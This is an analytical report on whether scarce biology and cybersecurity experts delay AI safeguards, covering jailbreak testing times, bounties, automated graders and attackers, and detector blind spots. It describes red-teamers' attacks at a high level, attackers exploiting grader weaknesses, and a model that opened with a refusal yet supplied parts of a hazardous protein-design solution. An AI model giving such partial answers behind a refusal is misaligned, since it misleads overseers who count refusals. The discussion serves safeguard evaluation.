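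Whether these jobs need biosecurity and cybersecurity experts depends on what the evaluator has to decide. Suppose a developer promises in its policy that a classifier checks every conversation about viruses. Verifying this means reading logs and interviewing engineers, and an ordinary technology auditor could probably do most of that. Deciding whether the classifier blocks the right conversations also requires someone who understands virology. A law that required only the first kind of audit would add very little to the demand for domain experts.

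The same goes for embedded evaluators. An evaluator who watches how a company trains its models and how it decides to release them would mostly need skill in testing AI systems. METR, which Anthropic has asked to review its July incidents, specialises in that rather than in biology.

Embedding would put more strain on the supply of experts if it did include biologists, because a person who works inside one company is harder to share. If five developers each embedded two virologists, those ten people would have little time for anyone else. A visiting team of two could serve all five developers in turn, as long as they didn't all want it at once. But embedded experts wouldn't have to relearn a company's systems before every test, so they might get more done per hour.

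Private evaluators might also take over some of the government's work. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, told the Associated Press that the government's mission is unclear if companies are setting up internal evaluations and hiring outside firms. CAISI could leave routine tests to those firms and keep its small staff for classified work. But developers can limit what private evaluators see or stop using them, so governments may want to repeat some tests themselves.

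### Whether sharing causes delays

Sharing can also reduce the hours of expert work that developers need. Irregular can reuse a simulated network for several clients, and SecureBio can do the same with its questions. AISI and CAISI have agreed to share research and testing. A safeguard built with one developer can sometimes serve others, as Anthropic hoped its nuclear classifier would.

OpenAI has also saved evaluators' time by asking outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating its tests. The company's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how it did this for its open-weight model gpt-oss. Before releasing the model, OpenAI retrained it to behave as dangerously as possible, to estimate the worst that an attacker could do with it. Repeating that work would have been expensive. The review still took several weeks, and assessors who check a developer's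 work may miss problems they would have found in their own tests.

Some shared evaluators also work quickly. AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. Irregular says it usually completes an evaluation in about 48 to 72 hours, typically running thousands of simulations or more, though The Indian Express described Irregular's tests as taking days or weeks, depending on the model and the kind of test. An evaluator with a months-long queue could hardly meet these schedules.

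These examples are weaker evidence than they may seem. AISI may well have had access to Mythos before the announcement, in which case its tests took longer than six days. Irregular's figure includes the time taken to run a test but not the time experts take to design one. Both examples also concern cybersecurity, which is easier to test automatically than biology. Neither SecureBio nor the government institutes have given a comparable turnaround time for biological tests.

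None of the published accounts from these developers, evaluators and institutes describes a developer waiting for an expert, an evaluator refusing work because it had too few staff, or two companies competing for a virologist's time in the same week. But the evaluators are small enough that a queue could form when several developers need tests at once.

A queue could also exist without anyone reporting it. Contracts between developers and evaluators are usually confidential, and a contractor has little to gain from announcing that it turns away clients. A shortage may also lead to a smaller test rather than a delay. Evaluators could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing, without naming clients, how long clients wait for a test to begin and how many requests they decline.

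## How a shared pool limits work done in parallel

Developers have to wait for experts when they need more hours in a given week than the experts can give. The simple calculation below shows when a shared pool of experts would start to delay safeguards. Its numbers are illustrative because no developer has published the real ones.

### The basic calculation

Suppose n safeguard projects start on the same day and share one pool of experts equally. Each project needs W expert-hours, and the experts together supply C hours a week. Each project also takes at least L weeks, however many experts help, because engineers have to build software, train classifiers and fix the weaknesses that testers find. The engineering and the expert work happen at the same time.

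Together the projects need n × W expert-hours, which takes the pool nW/C weeks. No project can finish in less than L weeks, so the lead time is whichever of the two is longer:

lead time = max(L, nW/C)

For example, a pool of 30 experts who each give 20 hours a week supplies 600 expert-hours a week, so C is 600. Each project in this example needs 1,800 expert-hours and at least 8 weeks.

| Projects starting together | Weeks the pool needs | Lead time for each project |
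|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 weeks |
| 2 | 6 | 8 weeks |
| 3 | 9 | 9 weeks |
| 4 | 12 | 12 weeks |
| 5 | 15 | 15 weeks |

Expert time becomes the binding constraint when n is greater than LC/W, which is about 2.7 here. With one or two projects, hiring more experts would not make any safeguard ready sooner. From the third project on, each new project adds as much as three weeks to every project's lead time, so a developer could fall behind schedule because of a competitor's project it doesn't know about.

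A small pool slows every project, but it limits how many can be completed only if the developers also have a deadline. In eight weeks the pool supplies 4,800 hours, enough for two complete projects. If five developers all insisted on releasing after eight weeks, each would get 960 hours, or 53 percent of what it needed, and would release with unfinished safeguards.

### Taking turns, starting later and reusing work

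The five projects would be ready sooner on average if the experts finished one project's work before starting the next, instead of dividing their time equally. If the engineers on all five carried on as before, the projects would be ready after 8, 8, 9, 12 and 15 weeks. That is an average of 10.4 weeks instead of 15, and no project would finish later than under equal sharing. But one company would have to agree to go last, and rival companies that each hire their own consultants have no obvious way to decide which one.

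If the projects start three weeks apart, the experts can finish each project's work just as the next one begins, and every project takes only 8 weeks. But the fifth project starts 12 weeks after the first, so its safeguard is ready 20 weeks after the first project starts, later than if all five had started together. Spreading out the starts therefore helps developers whose models approach a threshold at different times, but does little for those who all need a safeguard by the same date.

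This version of the example also assumes that all 30 experts can usefully work on one project at once. In practice, some of their work has to wait for the engineers. For example, a biologist can't judge red-teaming results until the engineers have built a classifier to attack.

A shared pool of experts can delay projects that overlap, even if it has more than enough hours over the whole year. Five projects a year need 9,000 hours, and the pool supplies 30,000 in a 50-week year, so the experts would spend only 30 percent of their available time on safeguards. Yet if all five projects start together, they still take 15 weeks. Real projects probably overlap, since Anthropic and OpenAI first released models with their stronger biological safeguards within about two months of each other in 2025.

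Reusing expert work can shorten the lead time considerably. If the first of the five projects needs the full 1,800 hours and the other four can each reuse half of that work, the total falls from 9,000 hours to 5,400, and the lead time from 15 weeks to 9. If every project needed only half the hours, for instance because a common definition of dangerous biology already existed, the experts would finish in 7.5 weeks. The lead time would then return to 8 weeks, because the engineering would be the bottleneck.

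Developers can probably reuse less of their earlier work when they face a new threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safeguards that build on those for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and testers could rerun old jailbreaks to check that they still failed. For the High threshold in biology, OpenAI already had three detailed attack scenarios. To prepare for the Critical threshold, it is writing four more, and it held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, including virologists and synthetic biologists. Much of the thinking has to start again because the new scenarios involve an expert with a novel pathogen rather than a novice with a known one.

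### Waiting for a busy specialist

In the example so far, everybody knows when the projects will start. Real requests for expert help are less predictable, and some jobs take much longer than others. A developer may therefore have to wait even if the experts have enough hours on average.

In the simplest model of a queue, one specialist does one job at a time, in the order requests arrive. Requests come at random, and many jobs are short while a few are very long. If the specialist is busy for a share u of the time, the average wait before a job starts is u/(1 − u) times the average job length.

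| Share of time busy | Average wait, in average jobs | Wait if an average job takes three days |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 | 3 days |
| 80 percent | 4 | 12 days |
| 90 percent | 9 | 27 days |
| 95 percent | 19 | 57 days |

A specialist who goes from 80 to 95 percent busy does less than a fifth more work, but clients wait almost five times as long. This is because the specialist needs spare time to clear the backlog after a busy spell, and has hardly any at 95 percent.

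Irregular, the cyber evaluator, says its evaluations usually take up to three days. A short test can still follow a long wait, and the company has not said how busy its staff are. Any organisation that pays for scarce experts will be tempted to keep them fully occupied, which saves money but makes the queue longer.

The average wait depends on how regular the work is. It would be half as long if every job took exactly the same time, and longer if requests came in bunches, as they might when several companies' models approach the same threshold.

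The wait depends even more on whether the experts can stand in for one another. If five specialists can all do the same jobs and each is busy 80 percent of the time, a client waits on average about half the length of a typical job. With one equally busy specialist working alone, the wait is four times the length of a typical job. When a long job ties up one of the five, the others can take the next request. A pool of 30 interchangeable biologists would hardly ever have a queue unless it was very close to fully booked. Queues are much more likely to form when only one or two people can do a particular job.

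### Adding people to a late project

A developer that has fallen behind might try to catch up by hiring more experts. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which is now called Brooks's law. Some tasks can't be split up, and newcomers have to learn about the project from people who would otherwise be working on it. A bigger team also spends more time keeping its members informed, since five people form 10 pairs who may need to talk to each other and ten people form 45.

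Suppose four experts, each working 20 hours a week, have 160 hours of work left on a safeguard. They would finish in two weeks. Now suppose two more experts join, spend those two weeks learning how the safeguard works, and each take up 10 hours a week of the original team's time. After two weeks, the team has done only 120 hours of the work. All six experts then need about two more working days to finish, so adding people has delayed the project by that long.

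If the four experts had 480 hours of work left, they would need six weeks on their own, or five with the two newcomers. The extra help saves time if it arrives early enough, so a developer gains more from a good forecast of when its model will cross a threshold than from a generous hiring budget afterwards.

Brooks called his law an oversimplification, and it fits some kinds of safeguard work better than others. Once the rules are clear, two biologists can label almost twice as many examples as one, but two who are writing a threat model have to agree on it, and adding a third may slow them down.

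There is some evidence that outside testers also take time to become useful. Four private red-teaming companies looked for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says that working with testers over several launches lets them learn its policies, marking criteria and safeguards, and refine their attacks. It doesn't say how long this takes or how much worse a new team would do. But if familiarity matters, a developer can't fully replace a busy testing company by hiring another.

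### Why the rarest skill matters most

The example also wrongly treats all 30 experts as interchangeable. A specialist in breaking into web browsers can't take over from a virologist. Even within biology, only a few people can both judge work on dangerous viruses and attack an AI model well.

Suppose two of the 30 experts have both of these skills, and 180 of each project's 1,800 expert-hours need somebody who has both. Together, the two supply 40 hours a week. Five projects need 900 of their hours, so the lead time rises from 15 weeks to 22.5, even though the number of experts and the total amount of work haven't changed. The other 28 experts finish their share in about 14.5 weeks and then have nothing to do. Even two projects would now take 9 weeks, although the pool as a whole has hours to spare.

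Hiring ten more biologists who can't attack models would not get the five projects done any sooner. Training one of the 28 to do the rarer job would bring the projects back to 15 weeks, not counting the training time. Each kind of expert therefore needs a separate calculation, and the slowest group sets the lead time.

For the same reason, a developer working on both biology and cybersecurity should count as one project in each of two pools of experts. Combining the pools and their projects overstates both how flexible the supply of experts is and how much demand each group faces.

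### Better safeguards take longer to test

Each project may also need more hours over time. The clearest measurement is in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which compares two models released six months apart. AISI recorded how long an expert red-teamer took to find a universal jailbreak that got each model to answer requests for help with biological misuse.

The red-teamer jailbroke the older model in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public, but needed more than seven hours and a new kind of attack to jailbreak the newer one. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, but the time needed to find one rose about 40-fold.

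In the UK government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, ministers present this as a 40-fold improvement. The safeguards did improve that much, but the people who have to test them also need 40 times as much effort to find one weakness.

If testers find no jailbreak, they have shown only that finding one takes longer than the test lasted. One hour of testing would have been enough to find a jailbreak in the older model, but it would have revealed very little about whether the newer one could withstand seven hours. To show that a safeguard can withstand 40 hours of expert attack, experts have to spend at least 40 hours attacking it, and they may have to start again whenever the developer changes it.

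AISI had the same problem with a later model. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for cyber requests. OpenAI then made several changes to its safeguards, but AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

The 40-fold figure comes from only two models, which AISI does not name, and a red-teamer may get lucky or unlucky. Xander Davies of AISI calls the time needed for an attack a "pretty rough metric". Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The time also varied among the latest models from different developers, from about 30 minutes for some to about five hours for others.

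Testing also does not automatically take more work as models become more capable. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI attributes most of the progress to the money and effort that developers put into their defences. A model with neglected safeguards is quick to test, because the first attack will probably work.

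Seven hours is also far less than the 1,800 in the example. Another 40-fold rise would bring the total to 280 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work for one person, which could delay a release if only a few people were able to do the work. Such a rise may not happen, and the UK government stresses that AISI's results are not a prediction. But Davies expects attacks to become more complex as defences improve.

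Jailbreak specialists, rather than biologists, work most of these hours. AISI timed how long it took to get past the safeguards, and warns that this doesn't capture whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. The 40-fold rise is therefore good evidence of growing demand for people who can break AI models, but little evidence about demand for virologists.

### How much depends on the unknown numbers

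No developer has published all four numbers the formula needs. The table shows how doubling or halving one number, while the others stay the same, affects the five projects in the example, which take 15 weeks.

| Input | If it doubles | If it halves |
|---|---|---|
| Projects (n = 5) | 30 weeks | 8 weeks for two projects, 9 for three |
| Expert-hours per project (W = 1,800) | 30 weeks | 8 weeks |
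| Expert-hours supplied each week (C = 600) | 8 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Minimum time (L = 8 weeks) | 16 weeks | 15 weeks |

Doubling the supply of experts has the same effect as halving the expert work each project needs, and either change would let the pool support five projects without delaying any of them. Halving the minimum time would not finish the projects any sooner, because the developers would still be waiting for the experts. Doubling the minimum time adds only one week, but engineering then becomes the bottleneck, so hiring more experts would no longer help.

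A modest error in any of these numbers can therefore reverse the conclusion, and they are uncertain by much more than a factor of two. Anthropic's 2023 biology project used a little over 150 hours of expert time. If a whole safeguard needed only that much, the pool in the example could support 32 projects at once. OpenAI's workshop for the Critical threshold would come to 400 expert-hours if all 25 people worked two eight-hour days, and at that rate the pool could support 12 projects. Both figures cover only part of the work on a safeguard, so the full requirement is probably higher, but neither is evidence that 1,800 hours is too low.

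The minimum time is just as uncertain. OpenAI's biological safeguards for ChatGPT agent drew on more than a year of earlier work. If a project needs 52 weeks of engineering and only 1,800 expert-hours, the pool could support 17 projects at once before any had to wait. A developer that already has most of its safeguards in place might need only a few weeks of engineering, and the pool could support far fewer projects on that schedule.

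The supply of expert time is also uncertain, because many experts have other jobs. If the 30 experts could each spare only five hours a week, the five projects would take 60 weeks.

OpenAI has disclosed more about computer time. For GPT-5.6, it reported spending more than 700,000 GPU-hours (in the equivalent of one type of Nvidia chip) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. For GPT-6 Astra, it estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated testing. The second figure leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, so the two don't show whether testing grew or shrank. OpenAI did not publish a matching total of human hours for the Astra tests, although its public account is a summary of a longer internal report.

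To fill in the formula, developers would have to publish the expert-hours each safeguard used, broken down by task and specialism, and how many of those hours went to redoing work they could not reuse from an earlier model. They would also have to publish how many hours a week their experts could offer and how long the engineering would have taken if an expert had always been available. An attacker would learn very little from these totals about how to make a weapon or get past a classifier.

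The most useful information would be four dates for each project: when the developer asked for expert help, when the experts started, when they finished, and when the rest of the safeguard was ready. These dates would show whether the engineers finished first and then waited for the experts.

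## What can replace expert time

Developers can reduce the number of expert-hours a project needs by giving some of the work to machines or to people with no background in biology or cybersecurity. The argument's fifth premise is that such substitutes do not remove the need for domain experts. Taken literally, this is easy to defend, because every substitute that developers have described leaves some work for an expert. But the conclusion also depends on how many hours of expert work remain and how many people can do it. If a substitute cut the expert work on a safeguard by 95 percent, the premise would still be true, yet experts would probably no longer limit how many projects can run at once.

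### Training data written by a model

A biologist who spent five minutes writing each of 10,000 training examples would need more than 800 hours. In the method that Sharma and colleagues developed at Anthropic, a model writes the examples, so experts only have to help with the written rules. When experts identify a new threat, they can change the rules and engineers can generate new examples.

The rules can be short. The published example for chemical weapons lists a few harmful categories and many more harmless ones, including perfume, fireworks and wastewater treatment. Sharma and colleagues found the harmless list essential for keeping the classifier from blocking ordinary questions.

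The rules for chemistry refer to the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in which governments have already listed the chemicals of most concern, so Anthropic did not have to make that list itself. Governments also list dangerous pathogens, but those lists are less useful because a technique for growing a harmless virus may work equally well on its dangerous relatives. Someone who knows virology still has to write the rules for such cases and check that the generated examples follow them, much as NNSA's specialists checked the labels on Anthropic's synthetic nuclear prompts.

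Later versions of the classifiers improved a great deal, mainly through better engineering.

| System | Ordinary traffic refused | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | About 44 percent | About 4,720 hours of human red-teaming, no universal jailbreak |
| Improved version, 2025 | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | Automated tests in the original paper |
| Production system, 2026 | 0.05 percent | 1,736 hours of human red-teaming, one serious weakness, no universal jailbreak |

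The prototype withstood the red-teamers, but it refused almost half of what users asked, so no company could have sold it. The improved version raised the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, all of types that Anthropic had kept out of its training data, compared with 14 percent for the model alone.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) followed this work in January with *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes the production system in the table. A linear probe, a detector that needs very little compute, monitors the protected model's internal activity while it writes. When the probe flags a conversation, which happened in about 5.5 percent of traffic, a larger classifier also checks it, and the system combines the two scores. This uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the researchers' baseline,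 a single larger classifier run on all traffic. Red-teamers found one serious weakness, which took them 30 hours. Exploiting it produced detailed answers to more than five, but not all, of the eight test questions.

These gains came from changes such as giving the classifier the question and answer together, and from running the classifier that needs more compute only when the lighter one gave an uncertain result. They didn't depend on many more biologists writing examples, so the substitute for expert time works well for training data. Experts still write and check the rules, as they did when Anthropic rewrote those for Fable 5's biology classifier, but the hours they spend no longer grow with the number of examples.

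### Public bounties

A bounty lets a developer pay outsiders for red-teaming. For the 2025 prototype, about 800 people applied to Anthropic's programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and a Claude model scored most of the applications. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and paid $95,000 in total. This came to only about $20 per estimated hour of work, because Anthropic paid mainly for results rather than time. HackerOne's staff used Claude to grade the 113 reports submitted.

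The roughly 4,720 hours behind the prototype were jailbreakers' time. Some participants were professors or academic researchers, but Anthropic did not select them for knowledge of weapons. The paper credits three of its authors with providing expertise on the types of harm, but its estimate of hours does not cover their work. The total therefore does not show how much biologists' time a classifier needs.

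Experts matter most in choosing the questions. Testers got an answer to the hardest of the prototype's ten questions in only four reports, but to the easiest in more than 30. So a developer could make the same classifier look strong or weak by choosing different questions. Sharma and colleagues recommend questions that a real attacker would need answered, and only someone who understands the process can identify them.

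Anthropic later made the bounty a standing programme. It offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its ASL-3 safeguards, depending on the jailbreak's quality and how widely it worked. The company calculated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours to find the best kind would earn $520 an hour. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* had announced an earlier round on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with rewards of up to $25,000.

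OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT agent to answer all ten of its biological and chemical test questions. Participants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders can learn little about the results. The process still needs an expert, since OpenAI has advertised for a red-teaming specialist who would make the final biological judgement on entries to its bio bounty.

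More recently, Anthropic reported in its June 2026 launch announcement for Fable 5 that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. This figure appears in the announcement's discussion of cybersecurity, and the part on biology and chemistry mentions no bounty. The 1,000 hours are therefore evidence about people who attack cyber safeguards and are of almost no use for estimating the demand for virologists.

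According to the same announcement, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a brief initial testing window. Similarly, bounty participants testing a version of the classifiers that preceded the 2026 production system found no attack that got detailed answers to every question, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A crowd can take over many hours of routine attacking, but it can't replace the few people who are best at it. When a bounty finds no successful attack, the reason may be who took part as much as the strength of the safeguard.

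Someone also has to judge what a successful attack obtained. After Fable 5's launch, a researcher claimed to have got past its safeguards. Anthropic responded, SecurityWeek's Kovacs reported, that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, with no meaningful uplift. To settle such a dispute, someone has to compare the answers with what an attacker could already find, and a jailbreaker has no special ability to do that. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks with its Glasswing partners. A good scale could let less specialised staff sort most reports and send only the serious ones to an expert.

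### Models that outscore virologists

Perhaps an AI model could do the expert's work. The best evidence for this comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) describes how they built it. They worked with 57 virologists to write 322 multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems. Many included images, and many drew on difficulties the virologists had met in their own experiments. The test's developers also tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine.

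The researchers compared models with specialists on questions from each specialist's own subfield, leaving out any that the specialist had helped to write or review. OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than 53 percent of the specialists, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than 67 percent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at the 75th percentile, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 were at the 89th and 95th.

In April 2026, SecureBio tested two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer one scored 52.0 percent on the VCT, higher than every specialist who had taken it. Among the models SecureBio had tested, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done this before. GPT-5.5 also outscored the specialists on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and of work with especially worrying human pathogens. On a further test, of knowledge that only a handful of people in the world have, it outscored every specialist except one,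 who had answered only two questions.

SecureBio also had its own experts question GPT-5.5 by hand, though a developer might reasonably ask why it should wait for a virologist if a model knows more practical virology than virologists do. Three SecureBio scientists, with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours testing how willing the model was to answer dangerous questions and finding the limits of its knowledge.

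Twenty-two hours is about one working day for each of the three. That time covers only one outside assessment, and a release needs more expert time than that. If it didn't, even a small organisation could test many models a year. SecureBio could be this quick partly because experts had already spent a lot of time writing its tests.

### From exam scores to judgements about harm

VCT scores are weaker evidence that a model can judge harm than they appear. The model that scored 52 percent got almost half the questions wrong. The marking is strict, since a model has to select every correct option, and the specialists scored lower. But a model that outscores specialists may still not be good enough to work unsupervised. A virologist who is unsure can ask a colleague or look at unpublished results, while a model may give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one.

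The VCT also tests something slightly different from what a safeguard needs. It excludes overtly hazardous material, so a high score is indirect evidence of expertise in the most dangerous topics. And judging whether a fix would matter to an attacker takes more than knowing how to fix a failed experiment.

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to score a model's answers about bacterial weapons for accuracy, completeness, novelty, how likely a user would be to accept the answer, and how hazardous it would be to the public. A virology exam tests accuracy fairly directly and perhaps completeness. It is a poor test of whether a novice would believe an answer, or whether the information is new compared with what is already in print. Some of the specialists were experts in covert operations by terrorists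 and states, which no virology exam covers.

A question can be hard, practical and about viruses without helping anyone build a weapon, so Anthropic did not aim for its classifiers to block the whole VCT. In tests shortly before their planned release in 2025, the classifiers blocked 72.3 percent of the VCT questions or the model's answers to them. They also blocked everything from an internal trial in which people had planned an attack.

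SecureBio's BioTIER test, with 542 prompts chosen by experts, comes closer to testing the required judgement. A model that refused the harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones would be a more credible judge than one that only did well on the VCT. GPT-5.5 answered about as many of the harmless prompts as GPT-5.4 and refused fewer of the harmful ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off.

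A perfect score on BioTIER would cover only requests, and a safeguard also has to judge answers. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then provided part of the solution. In one protein-design task, it opened with a refusal in every run, so a program that only counted refusals would have recorded a perfect result, but many of the answers still met many of the marking criteria.

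Another practical obstacle is that models with strong safeguards may refuse to do the expert's job. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of SecureBio's questions about worrying human pathogens, and GPT-5.4 refused 35 percent. A developer can use an internal version without refusals, but an outside evaluator has to ask the developer for one.

### Automated graders

Grading is where a model could save the most expert time, because every round of testing produces more answers to read. For example, Ackerman and colleagues put about 1,000 questions to one model, in more than one version, and got 942 usable answers. They considered long, open-ended answers unsuitable for automated grading, so 15 specialists each rated about 200 to 400 of them, or about 3,000 to 6,000 ratings in total. If each rating took six minutes, the specialists would have worked 300 to 600 hours to assess a single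 model once.

Some of the sorting didn't need a specialist. The project team threw out a few answers before the specialists saw them because the model had mistaken *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes disease in livestock and people, for Brussels sprouts.

Anthropic's machine graders remove most of the need for expert time. The checklist for each question lists details that recur in answers from a model without safeguards, and the grader counts how many of them a new answer includes. In the 2025 tests, an attack passed if its answer got at least half the score of the answer from the model without safeguards.

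The count can be misleading. The answer from one reported jailbreak scored 8 points out of 12, close to the 10 that an unrestricted model scored, but the researchers read it and judged it much less useful to an attacker because it contained the right kind of words without enough context to act on. The grader had made the safeguard look weaker than it was. The opposite error would be more dangerous, because nobody would have a reason to check an answer that the grader had marked as harmless.

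Error rates for graders are harder to find than scores for the models they grade. OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT agent is a useful comparison because it makes a similar judgement, and it missed 16 percent of the dangerous material in its test. A grader with that kind of error rate might be acceptable for comparing two versions of a classifier, because it would probably make similar mistakes on both. It would be much less suitable for deciding whether the better version is safe enough to release.

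An automated grader's errors also affect other figures that rely on its judgments. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its new classifiers stopped 98.3 percent of a set of earlier attacks that an automated grader had judged successful, compared with 93.1 percent for the previous system.

Developers can use an exam to estimate how much a jailbreak weakens a model's abilities, without asking a biologist. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, and it answered 74.2 percent correctly. Under two jailbreaks, its score fell to 32.3 and 49 percent. An attacker who used either one would get advice from a much less capable model. The researchers caution that attackers can probably find jailbreaks that weaken the model less.

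### Automated attackers

Models can also do some of the jailbreaking. Sharma and colleagues gave a model descriptions of known techniques and had it invent new attacks, which they used as training data. They warn that training on weak attacks can make a classifier worse, so engineers should first confirm that each attack works on a model without safeguards. OpenAI also ran large automated searches for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

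Anthropic tested Fable 5 with an automated attacker that ran for up to 400 turns at a time to try to get the model to complete a short hacking task. The model resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. The company notes that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real cyber operations; one required only encrypting files on a remote server.

An automated attacker needs a way to measure whether an attack has succeeded. In cybersecurity, software can often do this, for example by checking whether files have been encrypted. In biology, the attacker has to rely on a grader, and it will tend to find whatever the grader rewards. In 2025, human red-teamers' highest-scoring attacks exploited the grading more than they defeated the classifier. An automated attacker can do this thousands of times before anyone reads the results.

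Like bounties, automation therefore replaces jailbreakers' time more easily than biologists' time. This is still valuable when a project is waiting for jailbreakers. The best safeguards are taking longer to break, which suggests that such waits may become more common.

### Shared blind spots

The most serious objection to using models as judges is that a model can't verify where its own dangerous knowledge is incomplete or wrong. In Anthropic's checklists, for example, if the unrestricted model always leaves out the detail that a beginner needs most, the checklist will leave it out too, and an answer that supplies it will earn no extra points. If the model always makes the same mistake, answers that repeat it will earn points. More grading by the same model wouldn't reveal either problem.

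A fact missing from the checklist may well be missing from the product too, in which case the product can't give it to users. But the omission still matters if the user already has that fact and needs the product only for the rest, if the model that wrote the checklist had the fact but failed to identify it as important, or if the product is a newer model with more information.

Adding a second grader helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a test produces 1,000 dangerous answers and each grader misses 10 percent of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 10 dangerous answers will get past both graders, compared with 100 if they always miss the same ones.

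Anthropic's measurements fall between these extremes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how three detectors scored about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming. Two were separate classifiers of different sizes, and the third was the linear probe, which uses the protected model's internal activity. The two classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger classifier's. Combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run.

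This supports the objection, because detectors that work in the same way tend to share errors. It also suggests combining detectors that work differently. But all three detectors were trained on the same examples, and the probe was trained on labels that another classifier had produced. If the rules behind those examples omitted a dangerous technique, all three could miss it, and only someone with knowledge from outside the system could point out the gap.

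The problem is smaller in cybersecurity than in biology because engineers can run code in a simulated network to check whether a grader wrongly called it harmless, and biology has no equivalent test.

### Checking a sample

Developers can reply that an expert can find out how reliable a grader is by reading a random sample of what it graded, just as a pollster can estimate an election result without asking every voter.

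Suppose a classifier test produces 10,000 answers and an expert needs six minutes to judge each one. Judging them all would take 1,000 hours, while judging a random sample of 500 would take 50. If the expert disagrees with the grader on 25 of the 500, the grader's estimated error rate is 5 percent, and the true rate is probably between 3 and 7 percent. The developer saves 950 hours of expert time and still learns most of what it wanted to know about the grader's ordinary mistakes.

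Rare mistakes are much harder to catch. Suppose ten of the 10,000 answers would seriously help an attacker, but the grader has marked them as harmless. A random sample of 500 has about a 60 percent chance of containing none of them. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the expert would have to read about 2,600 answers, which would take 260 hours.

She can do better by reading the answers most likely to have been misgraded. Suppose the developer runs two graders that work differently, and they disagree on 1,000 answers, including eight of the ten dangerous ones. Reading those 1,000 takes 100 hours and finds all eight, assuming the expert makes no mistakes. The graders agree on the other two dangerous answers, and both are wrong. Reading a random 500 of the remaining 9,000 answers takes another 50 hours and has only about an 11 percent chance of finding either one. So sampling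 works well when the graders make different mistakes, but it is likely to miss the mistakes they share.

The total in this example is 150 hours instead of 1,000. The saving would shrink if several experts had to read each answer, as they did for Ackerman and colleagues. It would grow if the developer could reuse the results for its next model, though a new model may give kinds of dangerous answers that the old sample did not contain.

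A saving of this size could remove the bottleneck in some cases. If grading accounted for 1,000 of the 1,800 expert-hours in the earlier example, each project would now need 950, and the pool could support all five without delay. But the expert would be left with the difficult answers, which fewer people can judge. If the 180 hours that require both biology and skill at attacking models stayed the same, the two people with both skills would still need 22.5 weeks, however much routine grading was automated.

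## What developers do when safeguards are not ready

A developer that would have to wait 22 weeks for two scarce experts can release its model sooner. If a safeguard is unfinished when the release date arrives, the developer has four options. It can delay the release, release the model only to a few trusted users, release it to everyone but block far more requests than necessary, or release it with weak protection and accept the risk. In 2026 developers often combined two or three of these options.

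A shortage of experts could be the reason for any of the four, so an on-time release doesn't prove that the developer had all the experts it wanted. Broad blocking is especially tempting because it takes little expert work. The 30 experts in the earlier example could support only two projects at once without delay. If a crude rule that blocks almost all biology needed 200 hours per project instead of 1,800, the same experts could support 24. But each developer would still need the other 1,600 hours if it later wanted a precise safeguard. Developers would then be waiting for experts after release instead of before it, and biologists with harmless questions would have to wait too.

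### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to its Glasswing partners. It said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. On 28 May the company reported "swift progress" on those safeguards and planned a wide release within weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Meanwhile, it gave more organisations access, bringing the total to about 200 in early June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

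In the month before the wide release, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic probably believed that research and engineering work was delaying the safeguards and that staff from other teams could help within weeks. That counts against a shortage of rare specialists being the only constraint, but it could still have been one, because Anthropic couldn't reassign virologists it didn't employ.

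### The Fable 5 launch

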